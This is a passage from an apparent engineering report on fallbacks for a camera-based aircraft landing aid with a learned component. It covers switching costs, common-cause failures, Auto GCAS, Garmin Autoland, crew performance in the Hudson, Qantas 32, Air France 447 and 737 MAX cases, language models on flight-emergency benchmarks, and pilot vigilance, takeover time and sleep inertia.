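The least disruptive fallback is another sensor, such as satellite navigation or a radio beam, because the aircraft can continue its approach. But the landing aid is most useful where those signals are missing or unreliable, so the aircraft may have no alternative when it needs one. A less accurate sensor might still guide the aircraft, though only to a higher decision height.

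Switching sensors can also disturb the flight path. If the camera places the aircraft 20 metres left of the centreline and the satellite receiver places it 5 metres right, the autopilot's position input jumps by 25 metres, and the aircraft may bank sharply close to the ground. ASTM requires designers to prevent such transients, for example by limiting how quickly the guidance can change. But a gradual change keeps part of the camera's error for longer, which adds to the delay in the height calculation.

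An aircraft can go around without knowing the runway's position. It needs climb power, working controls, its own attitude and height, and a path clear of terrain and traffic. It must still land afterwards, and the cause of the alert may persist. If alerts on successive approaches were independent, an alert rate of 1.1 per cent would give two in a row about once in 8,300 approaches. If half of all alerts recur on the next attempt because the haze is still there, it happens about once in 180. Operators would therefore have to carry enough fuel to divert.

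Conventional automation can hold a height and heading, or fly a stored route, without detecting the runway. This gives the crew or a remote operator time, and it can take the aircraft to a better-equipped airport. It works best after a go-around, because level flight at 30 metres is seldom safe for long.

ASTM recommends that recovery functions return the aircraft to normal operation where possible, and requires an order of priority when there are several. For the landing aid, a sensible order would be to switch to another sensor if it is working and independent of the camera, then to go around, then to fly to another airport on conventional automation. The monitor should not switch back to the camera during the same approach, because patchy haze could cause "chattering", the frequent switching back and forth that ASTM warns against.

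### The cost of switching

In the illustrative example, the monitor raises 10,965 alerts in a million approaches, or about 1.1 per cent. If the aircraft switches at every alert and one switch in 10,000 ends in an accident, then

0.010965 × 0.0001 ≈ 1.1 accidents per million approaches.

False alerts account for about 1.0 of the 1.1 accidents. The switches also stop about 195 dangerous outputs, so the monitor reduces the number of accidents if more than one in 178 of those outputs would otherwise have caused an accident. That is probably true in cloud near the ground, but it might not be in clear weather when the pilot can see the runway.

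Even with a worthwhile monitor, the accident rate can exceed a safety limit. If each two-hour flight includes one approach, 1.1 accidents per million approaches is about 5.5 per 10 million flight hours. If the accidents were catastrophic and came from a single failure condition, that rate would be about 550 times the customary ceiling. Meeting the ceiling with the same number of alerts would require that no more than about one switch in 5.5 million end in an accident.

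Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would lower the number of accidents caused by false alarms to about 0.2 per million approaches. But a monitor that raises fewer alerts usually misses more dangerous outputs. ASTM asks designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate, but they cannot choose one until they know how risky the fallback is.

### Studies of learned components and contingency management

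Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report sponsored by the FAA, applied a different approach to a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway centreline after touchdown. They assumed that its failure would be catastrophic. Their safety argument uses three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative route to approval:

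- Intent: the defined behaviour correctly and completely captures what people want from the system.
- Correctness: the system behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the system that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Since engineers cannot trace a network's parts to requirements, Paul and colleagues base the argument for innocuity on a list of failures. Developers must identify every way the component could fail and counter each one, in the component or in the equipment that receives its output. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove the list is complete. Unanticipated inputs therefore remain a gap in the argument unless the receiving equipment can detect their effects without identifying the cause.

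The design has a camera on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own network, which estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its heading. An input filter is supposed to block images unlike the training data. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three channels disagree for ten cycles in a row.

Under that rule, no announcement follows if two channels make the same mistake, because they still agree. Ten cycles could also be a long time. At one image per second, the rate at which researchers collected the training data, an aircraft rolling at 60 knots would travel about 310 metres in ten cycles, compared with about 10 metres at 30 cycles per second.

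An announcement also does not steer the aircraft. Paul and colleagues rate both misleading data and the loss of all steering data as catastrophic, so rejecting bad data replaces one catastrophic failure with another unless a fallback exists. Their design allows for a human who can override the autopilot, but also for operation with no human. One possible fallback is to brake while using inertial sensors to hold a heading. With a heading error of 1 degree, an aircraft that starts on the centreline would drift about 17 metres over a kilometre, only just within the 22.5 metres between the centreline and the edge of a 45-metre-wide runway.

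The study leaves open how to define an abnormal image for the input filter, how to estimate a network's failure probability, and how to detect its failures reliably in operation. Another FAA-sponsored report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), assessed runtime assurance together with contingency management (planning and choosing responses to abnormal situations). It concludes that developers need better ways to manage uncertainty in the models, and recommends new AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring.

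NASA has flight-tested contingency management on small drones. Ancel (2022) presents an onboard system that works independently of the autopilot, predicts when the drone will break a limit, chooses among the available responses and changes the autopilot's mode if necessary. Ancel (2024) reports flight tests of this approach, in which either the system or the pilot could carry out the response. The untrusted function in those tests was the autopilot, so they are stronger evidence for the switching arrangement than for monitors for camera images.

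### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best service record for this kind of architecture comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on fighter aircraft, which takes control when a pilot is about to fly into the ground. In ASTM's worked example of such a system, the pilot is the untrusted function. The monitor predicts one or more escape paths from the aircraft's position and motion, compares them with a digital terrain map, and commands a recovery when impact is imminent. It returns control once the aircraft is clear.

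Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The US Air Force Research Laboratory estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) can prevent 98 per cent of these F-16 deaths. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. One of the survivors was a trainee who had lost consciousness from high acceleration (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*).

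These saves are good evidence that a switch can work without identifying the cause of the danger. Auto GCAS checks only where the aircraft is going, not whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. But a count of saves does not give a failure rate, which would also require the number of times the system acted too late or not at all.

Auto GCAS also operates in easier conditions than those of a landing. It relies on satellite positioning and stored terrain, and its escape manoeuvre is to fly away from the ground. Air Combat Command requires it to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. A landing aircraft approaches the ground on purpose, so a similar monitor would also need the runway's location. Auto GCAS is not known to contain any learned component.

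### Emergency autoland

Garmin's Autoland is closer to the landing aid's task. It chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops without human help. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. Garmin first obtained certification in May 2020. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 aircraft carried the system by October 2026, but that it had only one recorded activation in a real emergency.

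AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes that emergency, which occurred on 20 December 2025. A King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed, so they left the system on and supervised it. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

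The system automatically radioed that the pilot was incapacitated, although neither pilot was. Air traffic controllers closed the airport to other traffic, which shows that a fallback can affect people who are not on the aircraft. The operator described the emergency functions as "all-or-nothing", meaning the pilots could not keep some of them running and take over the rest.

With 95 per cent confidence, one success rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent, so the case for Autoland has to rest mostly on testing and conventional development. Garmin says the system does not work if the aircraft has mechanical problems, runs out of fuel or has jammed controls (ABC News, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*, 2025). Neither Autoland nor Auto GCAS is known to contain a learned component. They show that conventional automation can be a useful backup, but not that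 a monitor can recognise when a neural network has misread an image.

### Is there a simple backup for perception?

A Simplex design relies on a simpler controller that can do the same job less well. Critics object that no such backup exists for interpreting images, since developers chose a network because they could not write rules for the task. The monitor has a similar problem. Fenn and colleagues point out that many detectors of unfamiliar inputs are learned, and that checking perception may require trusted perception, which would make the argument circular. AVSI, an aerospace research cooperative, asked in an earlier project on machine learning when a Simplex design cannot work.

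The landing aid's backup only has to make the aircraft safe. It can do this without finding the runway, by climbing, if the aircraft has enough height, fuel and power. The monitor can also use evidence other than the image, such as the radio altimeter, position from satellite navigation and the geometry of the runway's four corners.

Switching to a fallback depends on having a safe action that needs no perception. Torens and colleagues intend their monitors for an air taxi that checks its landing site for people. If the battery is nearly empty and the camera cannot show whether the site is clear, the air taxi can climb away but cannot stay airborne for long. A Simplex design, which hands control to a simpler, trusted controller, seems unsuitable in that state, so the air taxi would have to decide earlier whether to land there, while it still had enough charge to reach another site.

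### When one cause disables both channels

A backup adds little if it fails at the same time as the main function. Suppose each of two channels fails on one approach in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one approach in a million. If 5 per cent of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, then

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051,

or about one approach in 20,000. Making each channel twice as reliable against its separate faults would hardly change that figure.

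Extra cameras provide little protection against sources of error that affect every image. Paul and colleagues used a publicly available network trained on simulated images from morning, afternoon, overcast and night conditions. Its average squared error was about four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions. If all three channels used that network, darkness would make them all less accurate at once.

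Different types of sensor can also share a weakness. For example, the camera's position solver and the satellite approach may use the same outdated runway coordinates. They would agree but both be wrong, so a monitor that compared them would find no fault.

The usual remedy is to choose channels that work in different ways. Auto GCAS's saves support this approach, because acceleration that makes a pilot unconscious does not stop the computer. A go-around on inertial sensors and a radio altimeter would still work in haze or with an outdated runway database. It would, however, share the aircraft's engines, controls and electrical power with the landing aid, so designers also need to separate power supplies and computers where they can.

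Engineers can search for shared equipment more thoroughly than for unanticipated images, because an aircraft has a finite number of sensors, wires, databases and computers. They can trace each one and ask what would happen if it failed. Shared causes outside the aircraft, such as volcanic ash that obscures the camera and damages the engines, are harder to list. The best protection against them is a backup that relies on as little as possible.

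## What the record shows about crews in rare situations

Airliners already carry one fallback that nobody has to design separately for each danger: their pilots. The case for relying on them in unforeseen situations has three premises:

1. Nobody can list every dangerous situation in advance, so some will fall outside all procedures and programs.
2. People can reason from general knowledge, and can change their goal when the original one is out of reach.
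3. Accident statistics count the occasions when crews fail, but rarely those when they prevent an accident.

If all three are true, reducing the crew's role could make flying more dangerous, and past accident figures would give no warning of it.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but a prepared response can still work when the cause is unforeseen. If a kind of haze that nobody has photographed misleads the landing aid, conventional automation can still fly an ordinary go-around. The premise matters most when no prepared response fits, such as when both engines have failed and the aircraft cannot climb.

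The second premise is plausible too. Suppose construction lorries are standing on a runway, but nobody has painted the crosses that mark it as closed. A pilot needs no training examples to know not to land there. But the pilot has to see the lorries in time, and in cloud may not see the runway until the aircraft is only 60 metres above the ground. The example also doesn't show how often people manage to reason this way under pressure.

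### How often crews deal with malfunctions

A joint group from the FAA and the industry, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), studied how airline crews use automated flight systems. Its main sources were:

| Source | Amount | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained observers' records of normal flights | 9,155 flights worldwide | The group received mostly combined results |
| Voluntary reports by US pilots and controllers | 734, from 2001 to 2007 | People wrote them from memory, and only when they chose to |
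| Accident investigations | 26 | The group selected them for relevance to its topic |
| Investigations of major incidents | 20 | They exclude events that ended as accidents |
| Interviews | 11 operators, 6 manufacturers, 1 training organisation | Opinions, though expert ones |

The group's first finding is that pilots often reduce risks and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. Regulators sometimes accept less precise or less dependable equipment because they assume pilots will check it. Removing the pilots would therefore also remove a safeguard that the approval of other equipment depends on.

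Observers recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20 per cent of normal flights. Malfunctions also featured in more than half of the major incidents and 15 per cent of the accidents. It is tempting to combine these figures into a risk per malfunction, but the result is absurd. If 20 per cent of flights but only 15 per cent of accidents involve a malfunction, the risk on a flight with one, relative to a flight without, is

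(0.15 / 0.20) / (0.85 / 0.80) ≈ 0.71.

Fifteen per cent of 26 accidents is only four, and an observer may note a fault too minor for an accident investigator to mention, so these figures do not show that malfunctions make flights 29 per cent safer. The group also warns that its percentages do not represent all the accidents and incidents of the period.

Most malfunctions also have a checklist, which software could in principle carry out, so the 20 per cent figure is better evidence that crews are useful than that they are irreplaceable. For failures without a checklist, the group gives no rate but names a handful of flights, including a British Airways Boeing 777 that lost power in both engines on final approach to Heathrow in 2008. Some interviewees feared that such failures were becoming more common, because manufacturers cannot test every combination of faults in closely connected systems.

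The pilots' union ALPA, which has an interest in the subject, supplied one of the group's three co-chairs. An article in ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) tells members that they "produce safety" every day. But Airbus, Boeing and several airlines also took part in the study, and its findings are unflattering to pilots. More than 60 per cent of the accident reports identified an error in manual flying, and pilots were overconfident in automated systems in roughly a quarter of the accidents.

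### Successes that nobody records

The group also found very few data on occasions when pilots or controllers overcame a problem. A NASA team (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) investigated this gap in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*. They compare it to a problem from the Second World War, when Allied analysts plotted the bullet holes in returning aircraft to decide where to add armour. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that they should protect the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Aviation's selected sample can mislead in the same way, although it lacks successes rather than failures.

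Holbrook and colleagues put the chance of a fatal accident on a commercial passenger jet at 2 in 10 million flights. At that rate, for every flight that investigators study in detail, about five million others receive little attention.

The team interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights at a US airport, and each described a specific unplanned or unexpected event from routine flying. The team sorted their actions into anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning. Some pilots had foreseen that a published arrival route would not work that day, or had an alternative runway ready. Others slowed for the aircraft ahead or listened for stress in voices on the radio. Pilots who had struck a bird warned the aircraft behind them, although this added to their own work.

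The team also searched recorded flight data for signs of such behaviour. On one flight, for example, the crew reset the target speed in time to avoid being too fast at 1,000 feet. Counting actions like this would improve on collecting stories, because analysts could compare how often crews act in time with how often they don't.

The interviews cannot provide that comparison. The pilots were volunteers, and the interviewers did not ask how often such events occurred and opened with a question that invited stories of successful adaptation. Holbrook and colleagues warn against judging a decision by its outcome. Abandoning a take-off, for instance, may be safer or more dangerous than continuing, depending on the circumstances. They also restate the 2013 figure more strongly than the original report does, describing it as malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention", whereas the 2013 report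 defines a threat as anything that can add complexity and might reduce safety margins.

The third premise is therefore true of the data, but it also applies to machines. Accident statistics omit most of the crashes that autopilots, warnings and stall protection prevent. Counting every success could make both crews and machines look better.

### US Airways 1549 and Qantas 32

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 struck a flock of Canada geese about 2,800 feet above New York, and both engines lost almost all thrust. Airbus had designed its checklist for double engine failure for use above 20,000 feet, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (NTSB, 2010). The crew had time for about a third of it. About ten seconds after the strike, the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine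 that generates electricity, a step so late in the checklist that the crew never reached it. Starting the unit early kept the electrical supply and the aircraft's automatic stall protection working. The captain landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived.

The captain's choices support the second premise, since he changed both the order of the steps and the destination. But the first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that no pilot could have restarted. The NTSB considers it unreasonable to expect a crew to diagnose such damage in the time available, and recommended technology to do it for them. Luck also helped, since the aircraft carried equipment for long flights over water, which this route did not require, and rescuers were close by. *Survival on the Hudson* (Rosenkrans, 2010) notes that the NTSB's findings confirmed the public's impression that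 good fortune played a part.

Investigators later replayed the emergency in a simulator. Pilots reached a runway in 8 of 15 usable runs, each time after turning back immediately. In one run, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the problem and decide what to do. That pilot did not reach the runway. The NTSB concluded that landing on the river had offered the best chance of survival.

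The replays also suggest that automation might have had an advantage, since a computer that recognised the loss of thrust at once could have turned back without the delay. But even pilots who expected the loss of thrust failed in almost half of the runs, and a failed return to LaGuardia could have meant a crash in Manhattan.

The crew of Qantas flight 32 had more time. On 4 November 2010, an engine on their Airbus A380 burst at 7,000 feet after they left Singapore, and fragments damaged the aircraft's structure and many of its systems. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's summary, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), credits the crew with completing the required actions for a "multitude of system failures" and landing safely. They spent about 50 minutes working through the warning messages. Their landing calculator at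 first gave no answer. The runway was dry, so they removed the settings for a wet runway, and the calculator then predicted that the aircraft would stop with 100 metres to spare.

The crew of this flight spent much of the time following procedures, although people often describe the flight as a triumph of improvisation. They used their judgement to decide how the procedures applied to an aircraft with so many faults at once. Five pilots were on board to share the work, which is far from typical.

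### Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, the speed readings were correct again within about a minute. By then the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft had climbed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

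The crew did not use the existing procedure for unreliable airspeed, so the accident provides little evidence about how crews handle situations that nobody anticipated. It does show that a crew can fail in an anticipated situation when automation suddenly hands over control. Pilots need time and practice for such handovers. The BEA also examined about a dozen earlier airspeed-indication failures on similar aircraft, in which the crews kept control.

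The designers' assumptions about the crew contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. It relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it repeatedly on two aircraft, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

In 2019, the NTSB reviewed Boeing's safety assessment and found that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the unwanted nose-down movement and counter it with an existing procedure. Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption reproduced the movement but not the false sensor reading that caused it, so they left out the stall warning and the speed and altitude alerts that the real crews faced at the same time.

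A developer of the landing aid could make a similar mistake. In the illustrative failure-rate budget, the monitor may miss at most 2.5 per cent of the dangerous outputs outside the operating envelope. If the developer assumes that pilots will catch nine out of ten of those that get through, the permitted figure rises to 25 per cent. Suppose the developer builds such a monitor, but pilots catch only half. The rate of dangerous outputs is then

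0.000005 + 0.001 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.00003,

or three times the target. A developer who wants credit for the crew's response should therefore measure it with pilots who have no warning and who face every alert that the fault would produce.

### Cases, rates and the argument against crews

A single rescue or crash shows that an outcome is possible, but estimating how often crews succeed requires knowing how many met the same problem. Only three crews met the MCAS fault. The day before the first crash, a crew with a third pilot in the cockpit had the fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and landed. That was the only success in the three attempts, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 90 per cent for the true success rate.

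Critics of relying on crews can point to how often human error contributes to accidents. FAA research slides list pilot error as a primary factor in 66 to 75 per cent of accidents, and Holbrook and colleagues cite analyses that implicate human error in up to 80 per cent. Critics can add that famous rescues are a selected sample, because improvisation that people call skill when a crew survives may be recorded as error when it crashes. Even a genuine rescue shows only that the crew did better than if it had done nothing. Showing that people do better than machines would require the outcomes of the same events under automation.

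This last objection is sound, and none of the four cases refutes it. The error percentages are weaker evidence, because they depend on how often everything else fails. Suppose equipment and pilots each cause 50 accidents in some period, and engineers then prevent 40 of the equipment failures. The pilots' share rises from 50 to 83 per cent, although they fly as well as before. The percentages also do not separate errors that a machine would avoid from errors that designers helped to cause, as they did with the 737 MAX.

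The disagreement becomes clearer as an inequality. Let v be the share of flights that meet a situation for which no prepared response fits, and let a and h be the chances that automation and a human crew would then have a fatal accident. Let e be the rate of fatal accidents that automation would avoid on all other flights, minus any that it would add. Keeping the crew in charge is safer if

v·(a − h) > e.

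With 2 fatal accidents in 10 million flights, and human error in 80 per cent of them, e is at most 1.6 in 10 million. It would be that high only if automation avoided every one of those accidents and caused none of its own. The crew's advantage in unforeseen situations would then have to exceed:

| Flights that meet such a situation | Required advantage, a − h |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16 percentage points |
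| 1 in 100,000 | 1.6 percentage points |
| 1 in 1 million | 16 percentage points |
| 1 in 10 million | Impossible, since it would exceed 100 |

Neither the 2013 report nor the NASA study measures v or a − h. People can therefore accept the same accident statistics and reach opposite conclusions, depending on whether they think crews save flights from events outside the manuals regularly or a few times a decade.

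Researchers could estimate a − h by replaying rare events in simulators, some with crews and some with automation. The crews must not know what is coming, and the automation's engineers must not have seen the events either. The second condition is hard to meet because engineers study every famous accident and add it to their requirements. For example, a system that handled a double engine failure over New York today would be responding to a situation already listed in its requirements.

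Until such tests exist, it seems reasonable to keep crews as a fallback where they have time, information and a working aircraft, as the Qantas crew did. The record does not justify assuming in a safety assessment that crews will rescue a fixed share of cases.

### Language models in flight emergencies

Large language models may now be able to reason from general knowledge, which the second premise assumes only people can do. These models learn from vast amounts of text and can operate other software. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of them on simulated emergencies in two light aircraft, a single-engined Cessna and a twin-engined Piper. The model read instruments and set switches, while a human pilot was assumed to be flying. The 73 tasks included engine fires, electrical failures and landing gear that would not extend.

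A run counted as a success only if the model reached every goal in the aircraft's handbook without breaking a safety rule. Each model attempted each task three times. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6 per cent of its runs, and it succeeded all three times on 53.4 per cent of the tasks. If its failures had been independent from run to run, the second figure would have been about 38 per cent, so some tasks must have been consistently harder for it than others.

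In two-thirds of failed runs, the model achieved the critical results, such as restarting the engine, but did not complete other required steps. Models often omitted a step that they had carried out in another run of the same task.

The most relevant failures came from reasoning that was sensible in general but wrong for the particular aircraft. After an electrical fire, for instance, one model left a standby battery off because the fire procedure had called for switching it off, although the handbook required it to be on when restoring power. Yuan and colleagues found 20 tasks in scenarios where several models gave the same kinds of mistaken reason. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40 per cent of its runs on those tasks, compared with 80 per cent on a comparison group. A pilot or a model has to use general knowledge when no procedure exists, and here it sometimes led to the wrong action.

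Yuan and colleagues compared the models only with each other and withheld the handbook procedures that a real crew could consult, so their results do not show that models are worse than pilots. Stronger models have also appeared since. However, every emergency came from a published handbook that the models may have read in training, so the test does not measure how they would handle an event that no handbook covers.

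Other recent work comes no closer to answering that question. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) uses 300 multiple-choice questions to test aviation knowledge for applications that are not safety-critical. *Improving Decision-Making of Civilian and Military Pilots Under Pressure* compares pilots, lay people and a language model on six hypothetical scenarios, but a model's questionnaire answers may differ from what it would do in a cockpit.

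*Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) describes a more realistic trial of an assistant that searches manuals and checklists for the pilot. In the trial, 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet through two emergency scenarios, with and without the assistant. The researchers were still analysing the results in January 2026. The trial may show whether faster access to documents helps a crew, but the pilots still made the decisions.

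Slow responses also limit what such models can do near the ground. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) uses models that interpret images and text to find safe places for a robot to go when its original plan fails. A single query can take several seconds. At the landing aid's normal sink rate of 3.5 metres per second, an aircraft would descend 17.5 metres during a five-second wait. A model this slow might help a crew choose another airport after a go-around, but simpler equipment would have to start the climb.

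## What a crew needs in order to take over

If a developer relies on pilots to catch the landing aid's errors, the pilots are part of the safety system, and the developer can write requirements for them as for any other component. A crew can take over only if it notices an alert, has time to act, understands the aircraft's situation, has practised the task and includes a second person who can catch a mistake in the response. If these five conditions were independent and each held 95 per cent of the time, all five would hold only 77 per cent of the time. For pilots to catch nine dangerous outputs in ten, each condition would have to hold about 98 per cent of the time.

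### Bainbridge's argument

Automation tends to weaken several of these conditions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mainly about industrial plants. Her argument applies equally well to cockpits:

1. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to automate. The operator keeps the rest, including the hardest ones, such as dealing with situations that nobody foresaw.
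2. The operator controls the process by hand less often, so skills fade, along with the feel for how the process responds.
3. The operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation.
4. Until then the operator has to watch, but people cannot concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can watch instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.

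Bainbridge concluded that the systems that need human help least often may require the most spending on training. She recommended regular practice, by hand or in a simulator, but pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault.

The landing aid shows how rare practice at taking over could become. Suppose a pilot flies 200 approaches a year with it. In the illustrative budget, the pilot receives about two alerts a year. An alert on an approach that is really outside the operating envelope comes about once in five years, and an alert that accompanies a dangerous output comes about once in 26 years. Dangerous outputs that occur either outside the envelope without an alert or inside the envelope come about once in 500 years in total. Almost no pilot would ever see one, yet a developer who counts on pilots to catch them needs every pilot to be ready. Improving the aid would make these events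 even rarer.

### Watching, and flying by hand

Experiments mostly support the claim about watching. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers do several tasks at once in a simple flight simulation while automation handled one of them. The volunteers missed far more of the automation's failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied, but they caught nearly all the failures when monitoring was their only task. A pilot on final approach also has to talk on the radio, run checklists and look for the runway.

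The evidence on skill is more mixed than Bainbridge's argument suggests. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were still fairly good, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a moving map, working out the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. Most pilots could therefore probably fly a go-around by hand if the landing aid failed, but they would find it harder to recognise that its position estimate was wrong.

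Training can also make crews seem more prepared than they are. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on familiar emergencies, such as a stall. The pilots responded well when the emergency came as it usually does in training, but less consistently when it came as a surprise.

### Sixteen seconds

At 140 knots, slightly faster than the landing aid's usual 130, an aircraft covers about 236 feet per second. On a 3-degree path its rate of descent is

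236 × sin 3° ≈ 12.4 feet per second.

From 200 feet, a common decision height, it reaches the ground in 200 / 12.4 ≈ 16 seconds. The crew has less time than that, because the aircraft keeps sinking for a while after it begins to pull up. With the earlier assumptions for a go-around (an upward acceleration of 1 metre per second squared and a clearance of 10 metres), the times are:

| Height when the fault begins | Time to the ground | Longest delay before the climb must begin |
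|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | 81 s | 76 s |
| 500 feet | 40 s | 36 s |
| 200 feet | 16 s | 12 s |
| 100 feet | 8 s | 3.6 s |

The crew gets only part of that delay, because the monitor and the engines also take time to respond. If the bad position estimate has also doubled the sink rate, the longest allowable delay from 200 feet falls from 12 seconds to 3.

Measured response times vary widely. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked drivers to take back control of an automated car in non-urgent conditions, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Designers of the Boeing 737 MAX assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted nose-down command within 4 seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than 10 seconds in a simulator, according to a US House of Representatives committee that investigated the aircraft in 2020.

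Startle adds to the delay. In a review for the FAA, Thackray (1988) found that a sudden shock disrupts simple manual tasks most in the first one to three seconds, and to a lesser degree for up to about ten seconds. Performance on tasks that require thought can suffer for roughly half a minute.

None of these studies measured a pilot reacting to a landing aid. Pilots rehearse go-arounds, and near the decision height they already expect that they may have to fly one, so they could plausibly begin within a few seconds if the alert were "go around". With an alert such as "position uncertain", they would first have to work out what was wrong, and 12 seconds is very little time for that. Below a few hundred feet, the alert should therefore command one action, and the aircraft should probably start the climb itself if the pilot does not.

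### An alert that is real 9 per cent of the time

Even a clear alert is useless if the crew has learned to ignore it. Because conditions outside the envelope are rare, only about 9 per cent of the illustrative monitor's alerts are genuine. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied how people respond to unreliable alarms while busy with another task, and found that about nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were genuine. If half the alarms were genuine, for example, they responded to about half.

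If pilots did the same with the landing aid, the monitor would lose almost all its value. In a million approaches, the aid gives 200 dangerous outputs outside the envelope, and the monitor flags 195 of them. Pilots who acted on 9 per cent of alerts would stop about 18. Including the 5 dangerous outputs inside the envelope, about 187 would remain, nearly 19 times the target of 10. If pilots acted on nine alerts in ten, about 30 would still remain, so they would meet the target only by acting on every alert.

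Professionals may cope better with false alerts than volunteers in a laboratory do. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts that warned US air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. Of these, 47 per cent were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond and no less likely to do so. However, the controllers could check each alert against the traffic on their screens, whereas a pilot in cloud has no view of the runway to compare with the aid's estimate. The pilot would also face a higher rate of false alerts, at ten out of eleven.

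Airlines could make a go-around compulsory after every alert, as they do when pilots cannot see the runway at decision height. Crews would no longer have to decide whether to believe an alert, but every false alarm would lead to a go-around. A second sensor could also help crews tell which alerts were real, provided it did not share the camera's weaknesses.

### Cruise flight with one pilot at the controls

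Aircraft makers have proposed relaxing the requirement for a second pilot on duty. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would fly alone during part of the cruise while the other rested or slept. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot on board for the whole flight. Between 2022 and 2025, the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) led a study of both concepts for EASA, with partners that included the German Aerospace Center. The study directly tested how well a crew member can return to a task already in progress, though it did not concern learned components.

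For *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025), researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They then compared one pilot with two in scenarios such as fire, engine failure and loss of cabin pressure.

Pilots already fly alone for short periods. European guidance lets one pilot nap at the controls for up to 45 minutes, then take 20 minutes to recover, while the other flies. Hilditch (2020) found that pilots took such naps on 46 per cent of 239 long-haul flights at one airline. A fair comparison for the new concept is therefore today's crews, in which one pilot is sometimes asleep. Rest periods under the new concept would be longer, at 120 to 150 minutes.

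### Waking up to an engine fire

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes the first experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator. Five crews arrived at three in the morning after sleeping an average of 3.6 hours. Later, one pilot slept in the cockpit seat while the captain flew alone.

For three crews, the news that their destination had closed cut the rest period short after 67 minutes. An engine caught fire three minutes later, about four minutes after the resting pilot had woken. The other two crews completed the full two and a half hours and met the same fire about 40 minutes afterwards. Average times from the fire warning were:

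| Action | Rest cut short (3 crews) | Full rest period (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Thrust lever to idle | 0.5 min | 0.9 min |
| Fire button pushed | 1.0 min | 0.9 min |
| First extinguisher released | 1.2 min | 1.0 min |
| Second extinguisher released | 2.0 min | 1.8 min |
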